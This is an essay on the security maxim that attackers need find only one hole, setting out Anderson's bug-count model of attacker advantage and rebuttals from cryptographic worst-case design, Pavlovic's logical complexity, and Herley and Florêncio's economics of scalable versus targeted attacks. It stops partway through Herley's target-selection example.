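# The maxim that attackers need only one hole, and its economic rebuttals

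## What the maxim says

For more than thirty years, computer security specialists have taught the maxim that an attacker needs to find only one hole, while the defender must close every one. Some call it the defender's dilemma, others the attacker's advantage. Lecturers and government advisers use it to explain why security is so hard. Security economists and many practitioners think it misleading, because finding a hole is a small part of what an attacker has to do. The dispute matters partly because it affects whether an organisation that cannot afford complete protection should expect any benefit from the money it does spend.

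### The classic wordings

An early version of the maxim is in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), which a committee of specialists wrote at the request of the Defense Department's research agency. The committee wrote that "the attacker must find but one of possibly multiple vulnerabilities in order to succeed", while the security specialist needs countermeasures to remove all of them. Their example was a safe with a noisy combination lock. Safecrackers might record the clicks and work out the combination, so the owner plays loud recordings of random clicking whenever someone opens the safe. The safecrackers then use signal processing to separate the live clicks from the recorded ones. The committee judged that the attacker has a large advantage, but only "until very late in the mutual evolution of threat and countermeasure". Later versions tend to drop that limit,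 though the National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002) reprints the passage with it included.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued more bluntly in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (1997) that the odds favour the attacker, because defenders have to protect against every possible vulnerability and "an attacker only has to find one security flaw to compromise the whole system". Attackers also cheat. Art thieves, for example, have cut through the walls of houses with a chain saw, which an alarm on the door does nothing to stop. Schneier compared security to a chain that fails at a single weak link. That link is often in a mundane part of the system, as when Netscape's security failed because of a bug in its random-number generator.

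In 2002 Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, both of Microsoft, broke the idea into four principles in their programmers' handbook *Writing Secure Code*, under the heading "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma":

- The defender has to defend every point, and the attacker can pick the weakest.
- The defender can prepare only for known attacks, and the attacker can look for unknown vulnerabilities.
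- The defender has to stay vigilant all the time, and the attacker can strike whenever it suits.
- The defender has to obey the rules, and the attacker can play dirty.

Only the principle about the weakest point is the maxim itself. The others add advantages of knowledge, timing and freedom from rules, and they are easier to dispute. Cohen (2003), in a scathing review of *Writing Secure Code*, asked what rules the defender was supposed to follow, and took the principle about known attacks as a symptom of programming without a "design basis". The rest of the review suggests what he meant. Cohen thought that chapter after chapter of the handbook dealt with one underlying mistake, the failure to keep data separate from the instructions that control a program. A design that enforces this separation blocks a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The principle about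 known attacks is true of a defender who works from a list of them, which is a poor way to defend.

Textbooks have a related rule, the principle of easiest penetration, which Pettersson (2005) credits to Pfleeger (1997) in lecture slides from Umeå University. Under this rule, defenders must expect an intruder to use any available means of entry, not necessarily the obvious one or the one with the strongest defence. The rule is more modest than the maxim because it concerns which route an intruder will take and leaves open whether any route is good enough.

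The blog post *Concentration of resources* (2004) reproduces a passage in which Schneier also puts the point in terms of resources. A defender must spread effort over every possible attack, while an attacker can concentrate on one. If a defender divides 100 units of effort equally among 20 routes, each gets 5 units, so an attacker who puts only 10 units into one route has twice the defender's strength there. But the post also describes a case in which the defender can concentrate and the attacker must spread effort. Screeners at Israel's Ben Gurion Airport ask a traveller a string of questions that follow a single story (where are you going, whom do you know there, how did you meet), and a terrorist with a cover story has to be ready for any line of questioning. The advantage belongs to whoever chooses the point of contact, which in this case is the screener.

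### The security mindset

The maxim belongs to what Schneier calls the security mindset, the habit of judging a system by how an intelligent opponent could make it fail. In *The Security Mindset*, he recalls opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to mail to the manufacturer, who would then send the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail. Schneier thought that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. Engineers usually think about how to make things work, and he doubts that thinking about how to make them fail is easy to teach.

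The habit matters because an opponent searches for a system's faults rather than stumbling on them at random. *Computers at Risk* describes a telephone billing system that records the time at which a call starts and ends but not the date, so a call of 24 hours and 3 minutes is billed as 3 minutes. Such calls are so rare that an engineer concerned with reliability might reasonably leave the error alone. Then bookmakers discover it, and they keep making day-long calls until the company repairs the system. The past rarity of long calls doesn't predict how common they will be once somebody gains by making them. Microsoft's *What is it that makes security hard?* similarly explains that security engineers face people who adapt to defeat them, while reliability engineers face machines, which do not.

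Someone with the security mindset will notice the hole, but judging whether it is worth closing takes other knowledge. A student in Schneier's essay noticed that a car dealership had handed over her serviced car after she gave only her last name. She then considered whether such lax security might make sense for the dealership. Schneier thought the answer depended on matters such as liability and insurance.

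### Three claims in one sentence

The maxim conflates a logical claim that one unblocked path is enough for a breach, an empirical claim that attackers therefore usually win, and a practical claim that anything short of full protection is wasted. A person can accept the logical claim and reject the other two.

The logical claim is true almost by definition, as long as a "hole" means a complete path from the outside to the thing worth protecting. But the maxim usually refers to a flaw or a vulnerability, which may not provide a complete path. If a flaw in a company's web server exposes only public web pages, and the customer records are behind a separate check, an attacker also needs a way past that check. In his phrase about one flaw compromising the whole system, Schneier assumes that people have built the system so that one flaw is enough.

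Simple arithmetic shows why the claim still worries people who run large systems. Suppose a system has 100 complete paths, and its designers have a 99% chance of closing each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they have closed them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 paths, it falls below 1%. So a big system will very probably have an open path somewhere, even if its designers are careful. That doesn't mean anyone will find the path, be able to use it, or want to.

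The empirical claim addresses that gap, and the best early evidence for it is older than any of the wordings above. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, drew on his experience as a US Air Force officer with "tiger teams", official groups that tried to defeat the internal controls of supposedly secure computers. In every evaluation he took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On one IBM machine that held sensitive procurement information, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. Multics, a Honeywell system with the best security design Schell had encountered, checked that a user had permission for a request and then carried it out. The team changed the request between the two steps. Honeywell corrected the flaws the team reported, but the corrections created a new one, and the team got in again.

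This is strong evidence that capable people could break the computers of the 1970s, but weaker evidence that attackers usually won. The tiger teams began as legitimate users, had official approval, and did not need to profit from the break-in. Twelve years later, *Computers at Risk* judged that attackers had a large advantage, yet reported that its committee knew of no successful systematic attempt to subvert any critical American computing system. It called this luck, and attributed it to the absence of malicious people who were both capable and motivated. That explanation fits poorly with the maxim, because if motivation was missing, holes alone did not decide the outcome.

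Schell had already warned against being reassured by a low count of known break-ins, which may mean either few break-ins or poor detection. German commanders trusted their Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War while the British were reading its traffic, and Schell's own team had deleted the record of its intrusion from the Multics audit log. But Schell did not think that attackers had to win. He wanted the Air Force to resume work on the "security kernel", a small core of the operating system that controls all access and is simple enough for people to verify rigorously. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, later tried to support the empirical claim mathematically by calculating how many bugs each side must find.

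Hardly anyone defends the practical claim outright, but it is easy to slide into. Young, in *Why Security is Hard*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, quotes a remark that if one overlooks the basement windows of a house, the number of alarms on the doors and upstairs windows does not matter. That is right about some spending. Suppose getting in costs a burglar $50 of effort through the basement window, $400 through the back door and $9,000 through the front. A burglar who knows the house pays the smallest of those sums:

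cost of attack = min($50, $400, $9,000) = $50

Adding another lock to the front door wastes money because the burglar's cheapest way in still costs $50. Barring the basement window raises that cost to $400. If the burglar expects to steal $200 worth of goods, breaking in is no longer worthwhile, even though the house still has two ways in. Partial protection is wasted when it doesn't raise the cost of the cheapest way in, or when the goods are still worth more than that cost.

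The specialists who repeat the maxim mostly seem to know this. Young concludes that perfect security is probably impossible and that designers must trade security against other goals. If incomplete protection were worthless, all protection would be. Howard and LeBlanc recommend defence in depth, meaning several protective layers that an attacker must pass, and they advise programmers to plan on failure. Schneier (1999), in *Risks of Relying on Cryptography*, holds that nobody can defend against attacks the engineers never thought of, but that good design reduces the risk and lets the owners upgrade and resecure the system after an attack. Even in his 1997 essay, which puts the odds in the attacker's favour, he remarks that criminals are often opportunists and that a system often need only be more secure than the next one. He makes exceptions for attackers who want one particular system, such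 as researchers after publicity or lawyers who need to discredit a piece of evidence. The practical claim comes closest to being true against these attackers, because a rival's weaker defences will not draw them away.

### One flaw, from discovery to profit

The easiest way to see how far a hole is from a successful crime is to follow a single flaw. In an invented example, 20,000 companies use the same web server, a program that sends web pages to visitors. Its programmer reserved space for 256 characters to hold an uploaded file's name but forgot to check that the name fits, so a longer name overwrites neighbouring memory. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone break the system's security rules, and it may go unnoticed for years.

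Eventually someone sends very long file names to a test copy of the program, and it crashes. A crash is a nuisance, but to break in, the finder still has to learn what the extra characters overwrite. The finder then has to choose characters that make the server run the finder's commands, on machines with different versions and settings. A working method or program that does this is called an exploit. Building one is called weaponizing the flaw, and the attempt may fail.

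While attackers can use the vulnerability and the maker has no fix for it, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Then a customer complains about the crashes, and the maker releases a patch, a change that makes the software check the length of the name. The patch doesn't protect a company until somebody there installs it. The delay between release and installation, called the patch lag, can be dangerous because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one and see what the maker changed.

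Suppose the attacker reaches a shoe retailer during that delay and the exploit works. The attacker now controls a web server that holds pictures of shoes. To make money from this access, the attacker might search for a way from the server to the customer database, copy the card numbers without setting off an alarm, and find a buyer. Or the attacker might lock the retailer's files and demand a ransom, but the retailer may have good backups and refuse to pay. Under the maxim, the attacker had already won when the long file name went through, after weeks of work and before earning any money.

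Practitioners have long considered what an attacker needs besides a hole. *Cost of Attack*, a slide on the website of the computing association USENIX, describes a test in which an outside auditor found telephone lines into a client's office computers, used them to reach the local networks, learned server passwords, and then triggered the alarms. The auditor had found more than one hole and still ran out of time. The slide nevertheless supports the maxim, concluding that a surplus of one resource can make up for a shortage of another and that the world contains enough resources to break any system.

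Three replies to the maxim start from different parts of the retailer's story. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, bases his criticism mainly on the attackers' need for profit, which means they may not use a hole that costs more to exploit than it returns. The second reply is that attacks have many steps and an intruder must get through all of them unseen, a problem some defenders call the intruder's dilemma. The third is that companies share repairs, because the maker of the web server writes one patch that closes the hole for every one of the 20,000 companies that installs it.

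## The case for a built-in attacker advantage

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that an attacker with very little time will beat a careful defender with a great deal of it. A list of successful break-ins can't show that attackers have this built-in advantage, because the victims may have been careless. If Anderson is right, the advantage comes from the size and complexity of the software, and giving defenders more money won't remove it.

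### Paddy and Brian

Anderson imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs. Each bug has a mean time between failures of a billion hours, which is how long a random tester would take, on average, to find it. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into the British Army's computer to get the list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the Windows source code, dozens of PhDs, control of the commercial laboratories that evaluate products and an information-sharing deal with allied countries. Anderson supposes that this gives him 10 million hours of testing a year.

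With a million bugs to run into, each hour of testing has about a one in a thousand chance of turning one up. So Paddy finds about one bug a year, and Brian, who tests 10,000 times as much, finds about 10,000. But Brian needs to know about the particular bug that Paddy found. The chance that he has missed it after T hours of testing is exp(−T/10^9), so the chance that he knows it is

P = 1 − exp(−T/10^9)

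| Hours Brian has tested | Years at 10,000,000 hours a year | Chance that he knows Paddy's bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 3,000,000,000 | 300 | 95% |

Paddy's hours don't appear in the formula. However little he works, the bug he happens to find is one that Brian has probably missed.

Anderson's paper overstates Brian's results. It has him finding 100,000 bugs in the first year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them, but that would take 100,000,000 hours of testing, ten times as many as the paper gives him. The first edition of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, also from 2001, gives the correct results for 10,000,000 hours, 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, in the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*. In that chapter, Brian reaches 100,000,000 hours a year only by drafting all of Britain's 50,000 computer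 science graduates.

Anderson revises the example in the chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* of the third edition (2020). Ahmed, who builds tools for the Iranian Revolutionary Guard, has half a dozen people and 10,000 hours a year. Brian now works for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and has 100,000,000 hours. Ahmed finds 10 bugs and Brian finds nearly 100,000. This time the chance that Brian knows any given one of Ahmed's bugs really is about 10%, and the chance that he knows all ten is less than one in ten billion. The slip in the 2001 paper made the defender look stronger than he was, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's case.

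Anderson also overstated Brian's chances when he wrote that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years. At 10,000,000 hours of testing a year, the chance is under 10%, and even with the drafted graduates it is only 63%. The probability of missing the bug after T hours of testing is exp(−T/10^9), so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3 billion hours.

Suppose Microsoft repaired all 10,000 bugs that Brian's whole organisation found in its first year. The product would still have 990,000 bugs, and Paddy's average wait for the next one would rise by only about ten hours, from 1,000 to 1,010.

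More generally, if a product has N bugs that each take M hours to find, the attacker needs about M/N hours to find one of them, while the defender needs about 3M hours for a 95% chance of finding that same bug. The defender therefore has to do about 3N times as much work, which is only 3 times as much if the product has one bug but 3 million times as much if it has a million. This is the best quantitative argument for the maxim, and it explains why the maxim seems truest of big, complicated products.

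Anderson thought governments' incentives add to the attackers' advantage. Suppose the head of an American intelligence agency learns of a new exploit for Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would get credit for its successful operations, while its superiors would probably never hear about foreign operations against Americans that reporting the exploit might have prevented. Smaller countries have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to spy on. So some of the testing hours that Anderson gives to Brian may in practice go to the attackers.

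### What the model assumes

Anderson assumes that the product has a huge number of bugs, that they are all equally hard to find, and that Paddy and Brian search independently. He also ends the contest when Paddy finds a bug, so Paddy never has to build an exploit or get past any other defenses.

Equal difficulty is the least realistic of these assumptions, but dropping it helps Brian only until the easy bugs are fixed. Suppose the product has 1,000 easy bugs as well as the million hard ones, and each easy bug takes only a million hours to find. Paddy's first bug is now as likely to be easy as hard. After a year Brian knows almost every easy bug, so his chance of knowing Paddy's rises from 1% to about 50%. But once Microsoft has fixed the easy bugs, Paddy can find only hard ones, and Brian's chance falls back to about 1%.

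The bugs in real products vary in how often they cause failures. For large systems, beginning with IBM's mainframe operating systems, researchers have found that the chance of a failure on the t-th test is roughly k/t, where k is a constant. The average time between failures therefore grows only in proportion to the testing. According to Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a million hours between failures takes at least a million hours of testing, up to a constant that depends on the quality of the code and the scope of the tests. The proof uses statistics that physicists developed for gases, which is why Anderson writes that Paddy has "thermodynamics on his side". Brian does better under the k/t rule than in the example with equal bugs, because each doubling of his testing (with repairs) doubles the time Paddy can expect to spend finding a bug. But progress is slow, and each new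 version of the product adds code with new bugs.

Whether Paddy and Brian search independently matters more. If they found the bugs in the same order, Brian would be so far ahead that he would always know Paddy's bug already, but he almost never does if they search independently. Real testers are somewhere in between. The reply about shared repairs depends on how often they find the same flaws, which is an empirical question.

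Anderson later acknowledged that this was open to dispute. In the third edition's *Economics* chapter, he asks whether real software resembles the early models or whether correlated bugs and the maker's inside knowledge skew the results. He reports Eric Rescorla's view that software is close enough to those models that removing one bug hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another. Frequent patching would then be a waste of money unless other people were likely to rediscover the same flaws. But Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that disclosures of new vulnerabilities in the core of the OpenBSD operating system slowed over six years. That is what one would expect if the supply of findable flaws can run down, at least in a carefully developed product.

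### Anderson's three ways out

Anderson considers three ways a defender might escape the attacker's advantage. One is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, so the product would have 10,000 useful bugs and Paddy would need about 100,000 hours to find one. Anderson replies that Paddy could recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other subversives, and that his side would still need far less effort than Brian's.

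That is true, but an attacker is still limited by the hours he needs himself. If Paddy needs 100,000 hours and can't raise them, it doesn't help him that Brian needs far more. A hundredfold increase in the hours needed to find a bug would stop many attackers without improving Brian's chance of knowing any given bug. The IRA might well find a hundred volunteers, but a lone hacker probably couldn't.

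A second possibility is that one repair removes a whole class of bugs. The web server in the earlier example failed because its programmer forgot to check the length of a file name. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can add protection against many mistakes of that kind at once. Anderson supposes in his 2001 paper that half of the security-critical bugs are of this type. Removing them would leave 5,000 bugs and only double Paddy's task, to 200,000 hours. Removing 90% would leave 1,000 and raise it to a million hours.

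In the first edition, Anderson considered the extreme case in which all the vulnerabilities belong to one class, so the model could treat them as a single vulnerability. By 2020 he thought the most common class had taken years to "sort-of-not-quite" fix, while new classes kept appearing. Class-wide repairs are a defender's most efficient option in this model, but they overcome the attacker's advantage only if they remove nearly all the vulnerabilities.

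The remaining solution is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find its bugs. Suppose this part has ten bugs, and because testers can concentrate on it, each takes a million hours to find. Brian's 10,000,000 hours now give him a better than 99.9% chance of finding all ten within a year, while Paddy would need about 100,000 hours to find one. Schell's security kernel was an attempt to build something like this. Anderson agreed with the principle but doubted in 2001 that the market would supply it, because a small, strict core makes applications harder to write, and operating system makers compete for application developers.

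It's also hard to draw the boundary of the critical part. *A Brief Introduction to Information Security* (Böhme and Moore, 2013) describes a computer as a stack of layers, with applications on top of software libraries, libraries on an operating system, and the operating system on hardware. A program can't defend itself against the layers below it. If an operating system's programmers design it to steal passwords typed into a browser, encryption in the browser can't stop it. So a company that has reduced its own program to 5,000 lines may still depend on millions of lines it has never read. The tools that programmers use to build software also need protection. Böhme and Moore mention an intruder who compromised the source code repository of a popular operating system and went undetected for several months.

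### Designing for the worst case

Cryptographers are similarly pessimistic, for reasons that don't depend on counting bugs. They assume that the opponent will find any attack that exists, because, as Böhme and Moore explain, attackers will adapt to any simple statistical rule that a defender relies on. Security engineers therefore imagine an adversary with extraordinary powers, perhaps the ability to observe every communication and alter messages at will, and ask whether that adversary could defeat the system.

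Average performance is a poor guide to security, as a hypothetical cipher shows. Suppose one message in a trillion causes the cipher to reveal its key. A company that encrypts a million ordinary messages a day would go about 2,700 years on average before this happened, and its tests would almost certainly miss the defect. But an opponent who works out which message it is and persuades the company to encrypt it has the key the same day. The phone company with the billing error made the same mistake when it assumed that day-long calls would stay rare.

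Cryptographers have made different assumptions about the attacker's powers at different times. Auguste Kerckhoffs advised in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy stole the design. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, assumed that "the enemy knows the system" and has unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography, assumed instead that the attacker has limited computing power, so a cipher can be secure if breaking it would take too much computation.

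This pessimism gives designers a way around the defender's dilemma. Rather than list every attack and block each one, they try to prove that anyone who broke the cipher, by whatever method, could also solve a mathematical problem they have good reason to think infeasible, such as factoring very large numbers. A successful proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But Anderson points out in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that attackers have broken many ciphers and protocols that had proofs, usually because an assumption in the proof was unrealistic or had become so. Even so, the designer has replaced an unlimited list of attacks with a few assumptions that other people can examine.

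### Attacks that exist but that nobody can devise

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) thinks that cryptographers put too few limits on the opponent they assume. They accept that he can't perform unlimited computation, but they still treat him as an "omnipotent programmer" who will find any workable attack program that exists. Real attackers have to think of the program first. Pavlovic asks whether assuming that somebody will discover every feasible attack is so different from Shannon's assumption that somebody will compute everything computable.

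His main example uses the open question of whether P equals NP, which means, roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

Pavlovic distinguishes the difficulty of constructing a program, which he calls its logical complexity, from the difficulty of running it. Suppose that breaking a system C would prove that P equals NP, and breaking another system, D, would prove that P does not equal NP. Cryptographers would be happy with C, because if P doesn't equal NP, no such attack exists. An attack on D may well exist, so on the usual view D is unsafe. But constructing the attack would require a proof that the best mathematicians have failed to find for decades. Pavlovic suggests that D would be secure enough for a bank account with $900,000 in it, since a thief would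 leave behind a proof worth more than the money.

This is a good objection to the idea that an attack's existence settles the matter, but it isn't yet a method of defence. Pavlovic leaves the technical work of measuring logical complexity to the future, and D is a thought experiment. Attacks that are hard to run also differ in practice from attacks that are hard to devise. If an attack takes a thousand years of computing, every attacker has to do that computing. If it takes a genius to devise, only the first attacker needs the genius, and everyone else can copy the program. The bank account in the example is safe partly because there is only one of it. If D protected ten thousand such accounts, a thief could take $9 billion, and giving up the prize would matter little. Pavlovic's limit also applies to what people can think of, and AI systems that search continuously may loosen it.

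The objection weakens Anderson's argument less than it weakens the cryptographers' assumption, because Paddy is already a limited attacker. He finds only one of the million bugs each year, and he wins because Brian is limited too. If a product has only a handful of flaws, Anderson's statistics no longer help the attacker much, and the pessimist has to rely on the claim Pavlovic attacks, that the opponent will find whatever flaws exist.

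Pavlovic also disputes the maxim directly, calling it the Fortification Principle. In his toy game, an attacker and a defender have equal forces to spread along borders of equal length. If the defender retreats into a compact circle and only reacts to pushes, the attacker can surround the circle, see where the defence is thinnest and push there. The defender can instead let the attacker in at one place, watch what they do and use that to block later moves. Security staff do this with honeypots, decoy systems that they want intruders to attack. In the game, the defender wins this way only if they have territory to spare and the attacker blindly sticks to the original plan. So whether the maxim holds depends on how the defender plays, though the game is too crude to show who usually wins.

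Pavlovic also suggests that defenders can gain by obscuring how their systems work, which contradicts Kerckhoffs and is more open to objection. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which hackers choose between open systems, which are free to examine, and closed systems, which are not. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw than honest researchers do. To take invented figures, if examining a closed system costs $5,000, a criminal who expects to make $50,000 will pay, but a researcher who expects a $3,000 reward won't. Honest researchers therefore examine the open systems, and criminals are more likely to be the first to find flaws in the closed ones.

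Park and Park prove that this holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of choices in which no hacker would gain by changing their own. The proof assumes that there are enough hackers and at least some honest researchers who can examine open systems at no cost. The result probably matters less for a system that honest outsiders would never study anyway. It also doesn't contradict Pavlovic's point about logical complexity, because a designer can publish a system that is still very hard to attack.

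### Where the worst case is the right one to plan for

Cipher designers are right to assume that the opponent will find any attack. Huge numbers of people rely on the same few ciphers, so one discovery can expose all of them, and copying the attack takes almost no effort. Opponents can also record encrypted messages today and wait for better computers. Böhme and Moore calculate that if computers double in speed every 18 months, a search through all possible keys that would take four years today would take three months if it began six years from now. Replacing the cipher wouldn't protect messages the opponent had already recorded, and nobody can make a secret confidential again once it is out. The strict standard is also practical for a cipher, because a cipher is small and its designers can spend years on a result that everyone will share.

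The same assumption is right for a single system of very high value, whose enemies won't switch to an easier target. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes how Sandia National Laboratories and the NSA competed to find bugs in each other's designs for nuclear command and control. For manned space flight, NASA hired contractors to go through the code and paid them a bonus for every bug. Anderson recommends such hostile review because people who want a system to pass are nearly useless as reviewers compared with people who are seriously trying to break it. Even hostile reviewers can't prove that no hole remains in a large system, but they can make one harder to find, and for a nuclear weapon almost any increase in difficulty justifies the expense of the review.

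Anderson's example belongs in this group. The Army has one list of informers in Belfast, and if Paddy gets it once, the people on it may be killed. Paddy would spend his thousand hours a year looking for a way in even if the list earned him no money.

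## The reply that attackers must make a profit

Unlike Paddy, most people who break into computers want money. Between 2010 and 2014, Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio based their criticism of the maxim on this point.

### Why isn't everyone hacked every day?

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a chapter in a conference volume that Schneier edited, Florêncio and Herley (2013) begin by asking why internet users rarely had accounts hijacked even though they were extremely careless. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 41% shared passwords with others. In September 2010, 58% of Windows users were still running Windows XP, which was nine years old. If security is only as good as its weakest link, criminals should have been robbing these people regularly. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%.

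A risk of 5% a year isn't small. If it were independent from year to year, about 40% of users would lose an account within a decade. But that is still far fewer than the maxim implies for people who leave several holes open all the time.

Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, thinks the wrong prediction comes from confusing "sufficient" with "necessary and sufficient". Suppose Alice wants to keep out Mallory, who knows a set of attacks. Blocking all of them is sufficient. It is also necessary if Mallory will try every attack until one works. But if nobody is that determined to get at Alice, she may be safe with half the attacks unblocked.

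There are too few attackers for most people to have a Mallory devoted to them. The Internet had about two billion users when Herley was writing. Even if there had been two million criminals, about a third as many as there were software developers, each would have had a thousand users to attack. A criminal can write a program that attacks all thousand at once, but it tries the same few tricks on everybody and doesn't search for the particular mistake that Alice has made.

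If everyone had to block every attack, there would also be no basis for ranking threats. Nobody could sensibly call software that records keystrokes a bigger threat than a stranger looking over someone's shoulder. Herley knows that specialists don't really believe the absolute rule. He objects that they teach it anyway and then soften it with advice to protect things according to their value, which is too vague for anyone to work out which attacks to neglect.

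### The profit condition

Herley's answer, for criminals who want money, is to ask whether an attack pays. The condition is

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attempt and C is the average cost. The average has to include the attempts that fail. The cost has to include finding the victims and turning access into cash, as well as breaking in.

To take invented figures, suppose a criminal spends $20 worth of time on each attempt, and one attempt in 100 succeeds and brings in $1,500. The victim will see a thief who made $1,480 from one careless mistake, but the 100 attempts cost $2,000, so the thief has lost $500. A security engineer who studies only the successful attack will conclude that the hole is dangerous, even though a criminal who relied on it for a living would lose money.

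The condition puts no limit on an attacker if attacks cost nothing or if the prize is infinitely valuable. Herley accepts that in either case the traditional model applies in full and Alice can't neglect any defence. Many people treat the cost of online crime as practically zero, since a program does the work. Herley replies that free spam would overwhelm all other traffic, so if spam were really free, we would be asking why there is so little of it. Even if a program finds dozens of victims today, it is not obvious why it should find dozens more tomorrow and the day after. The program also usually obtains something, such as a password, that somebody still has to turn into money.

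### Attacking everybody or choosing a few

How the cost grows with the number of targets, N, matters more than its size. In a scalable attack, such as a mass e-mail that tricks people into giving up their passwords, doubling the number of targets adds very little:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

In a targeted attack, each new victim requires separate effort, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much, or C(2N) = 2 × C(N). Guessing a password from someone's favourite football team is targeted if a person, rather than a program, has to find out which team it is. Any attack that requires standing near the victim's computer is also targeted.

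A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people than a spammer for the same money. In one documented campaign, spammers sent 350 million e-mails and made about $2,800. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, assumes that they only just broke even, so the campaign also cost about $2,800. For that amount, a targeted attacker who spends an hour on each person and values her time at the American minimum wage reaches 386 people, while the spammers reach about 900,000 times as many. To match their income, her success rate multiplied by her income per victim must be about 900,000 times theirs.

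That is more feasible than it sounds, because only about eight of every 100 million spam messages led to a sale. The spammers made 28 sales in all, worth about $100 each. A targeted attacker who took $100 from each victim would need 28 victims out of 386, or about 7%. Herley allows that someone skilled might manage this, but he thinks it would be a bad business. Mass attackers drive down prices by flooding the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers. The targeted attacker's income falls with those prices, while her cost per victim stays the same.

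The attacker can instead look for people who are worth much more than average. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and she can tell who they are. Wealth is concentrated, and Herley concludes that a targeted attacker should ignore nearly everyone. He claims that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, which is probably much too low. In another chapter of Schneier's volume, Florêncio and Herley report that the richest 1% and the poorest 90% each hold about a third of American wealth. The 9% in between must then hold the remaining third, which on average gives them nearly four times the mean wealth. But even if 10% of people are richer than average, the other 90% are bad targets for an attacker who has to pay for each attempt.

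Mass attackers could try to get the advantages of targeting by personalising their messages. In an experiment that Herley cites, personal details raised the success rate of fraudulent e-mails from 16% to 72%. But each message in the spam campaign cost less than a thousandth of a cent, so multiplying the success rate by 4.5 would have justified spending only a few thousandths of a cent more per message. The personalising would have had to be entirely automatic, which seemed infeasible in 2010. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) suggests that artificial intelligence may have changed this.

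### The dog's name

A mass attacker faces a different kind of defence from someone who is after Alice alone. An attacker who wants only Alice's account is like the burglar who picks the basement window, so Alice has a weakest-link defence, in which her poorest protection decides the outcome. A mass attacker has to choose one method and use it on a whole crowd. Florêncio and Herley write the expected profit roughly as follows:

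profit = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first user falls for the attack, G₁ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and so on through all N users. s is the chance that someone else, such as a bank's fraud department, stops the theft. Each user's precautions reduce that user's p. The attack is worth running only if the total expected gain is big enough, so the users together have what economists call a sum-of-effort defence.

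Their example is a person who uses a dog's name as a banking password. Thieves could earn very little from this weakness. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, that 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and that 1% have a bank username that a program could find. If these are independent, one customer in a million has all three weaknesses. If that customer has $100 in the account, a thief who attacks a million customers gets $100. The attack is easy to think of, so perhaps 100 thieves try it. They all reach the same account, so each gets an average of $1 for attacking a million people.

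So the dog owner is safe because most other people have made different mistakes. Florêncio and Herley call this a free ride and conclude that diversity matters more than strength. If everyone picks a bad password in a different way, no single method of guessing is profitable. The related paper *Small World* finds that collisions between attackers always reduce the total they can extract, and that the loss grows as good victims become scarcer.

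The argument is convincing for rare mistakes but much less so for common ones. The 1% figures are assumptions, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If each were 10%, a thief would get into 1,000 accounts per million customers. That is $100,000, or $1,000 for each of the 100 thieves, which could easily cover the cost of running a program. The chapter's estimate for reused passwords also depends on its assumptions. It gives a thief with 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords only a one in ten chance of getting into a single bank account, partly because the thief would have to work out the bank username. That obstacle mostly disappears on a site where the username is an e-mail address.

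It also gives the bank a bigger role than the customer. If the bank stops 90% of fraudulent transfers, the gain from every kind of attack falls by a factor of ten. If Alice chooses a better password, it helps against guessing but not against software that records her typing. Many careless users may have escaped harm because their banks were careful, which makes it harder to know how much of the original puzzle the attackers' costs explain. Florêncio and Herley include both effects in their formula but don't measure how much each contributes.

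### Finding the one target in 10,000

A targeted attacker can't afford to attack at random, so she has to guess who is worth the effort. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would succeed and would bring in more than it costs. Let d be the fraction of the population that is viable, and let T be the fraction of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to stay in business. She looks for signs of a good prospect, such as a person's job or postcode. When d is small, Bayes' theorem gives

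P(viable | sign) ≈ d × P(sign | viable) / P(sign | not viable)

This has to be at least T. So the sign must be at least T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed, then T/d = (1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500. (The exact figure, without the approximation, is 526.)

It is hard to find a sign that good. Herley compares it with a mammogram, which in the study he cites detected 94% of cancers and gave a false alarm for 6.5% of women without cancer, a ratio of about 14.5. In a population of a million people, of whom 100 are viable, the attacker's prospects would be as follows:

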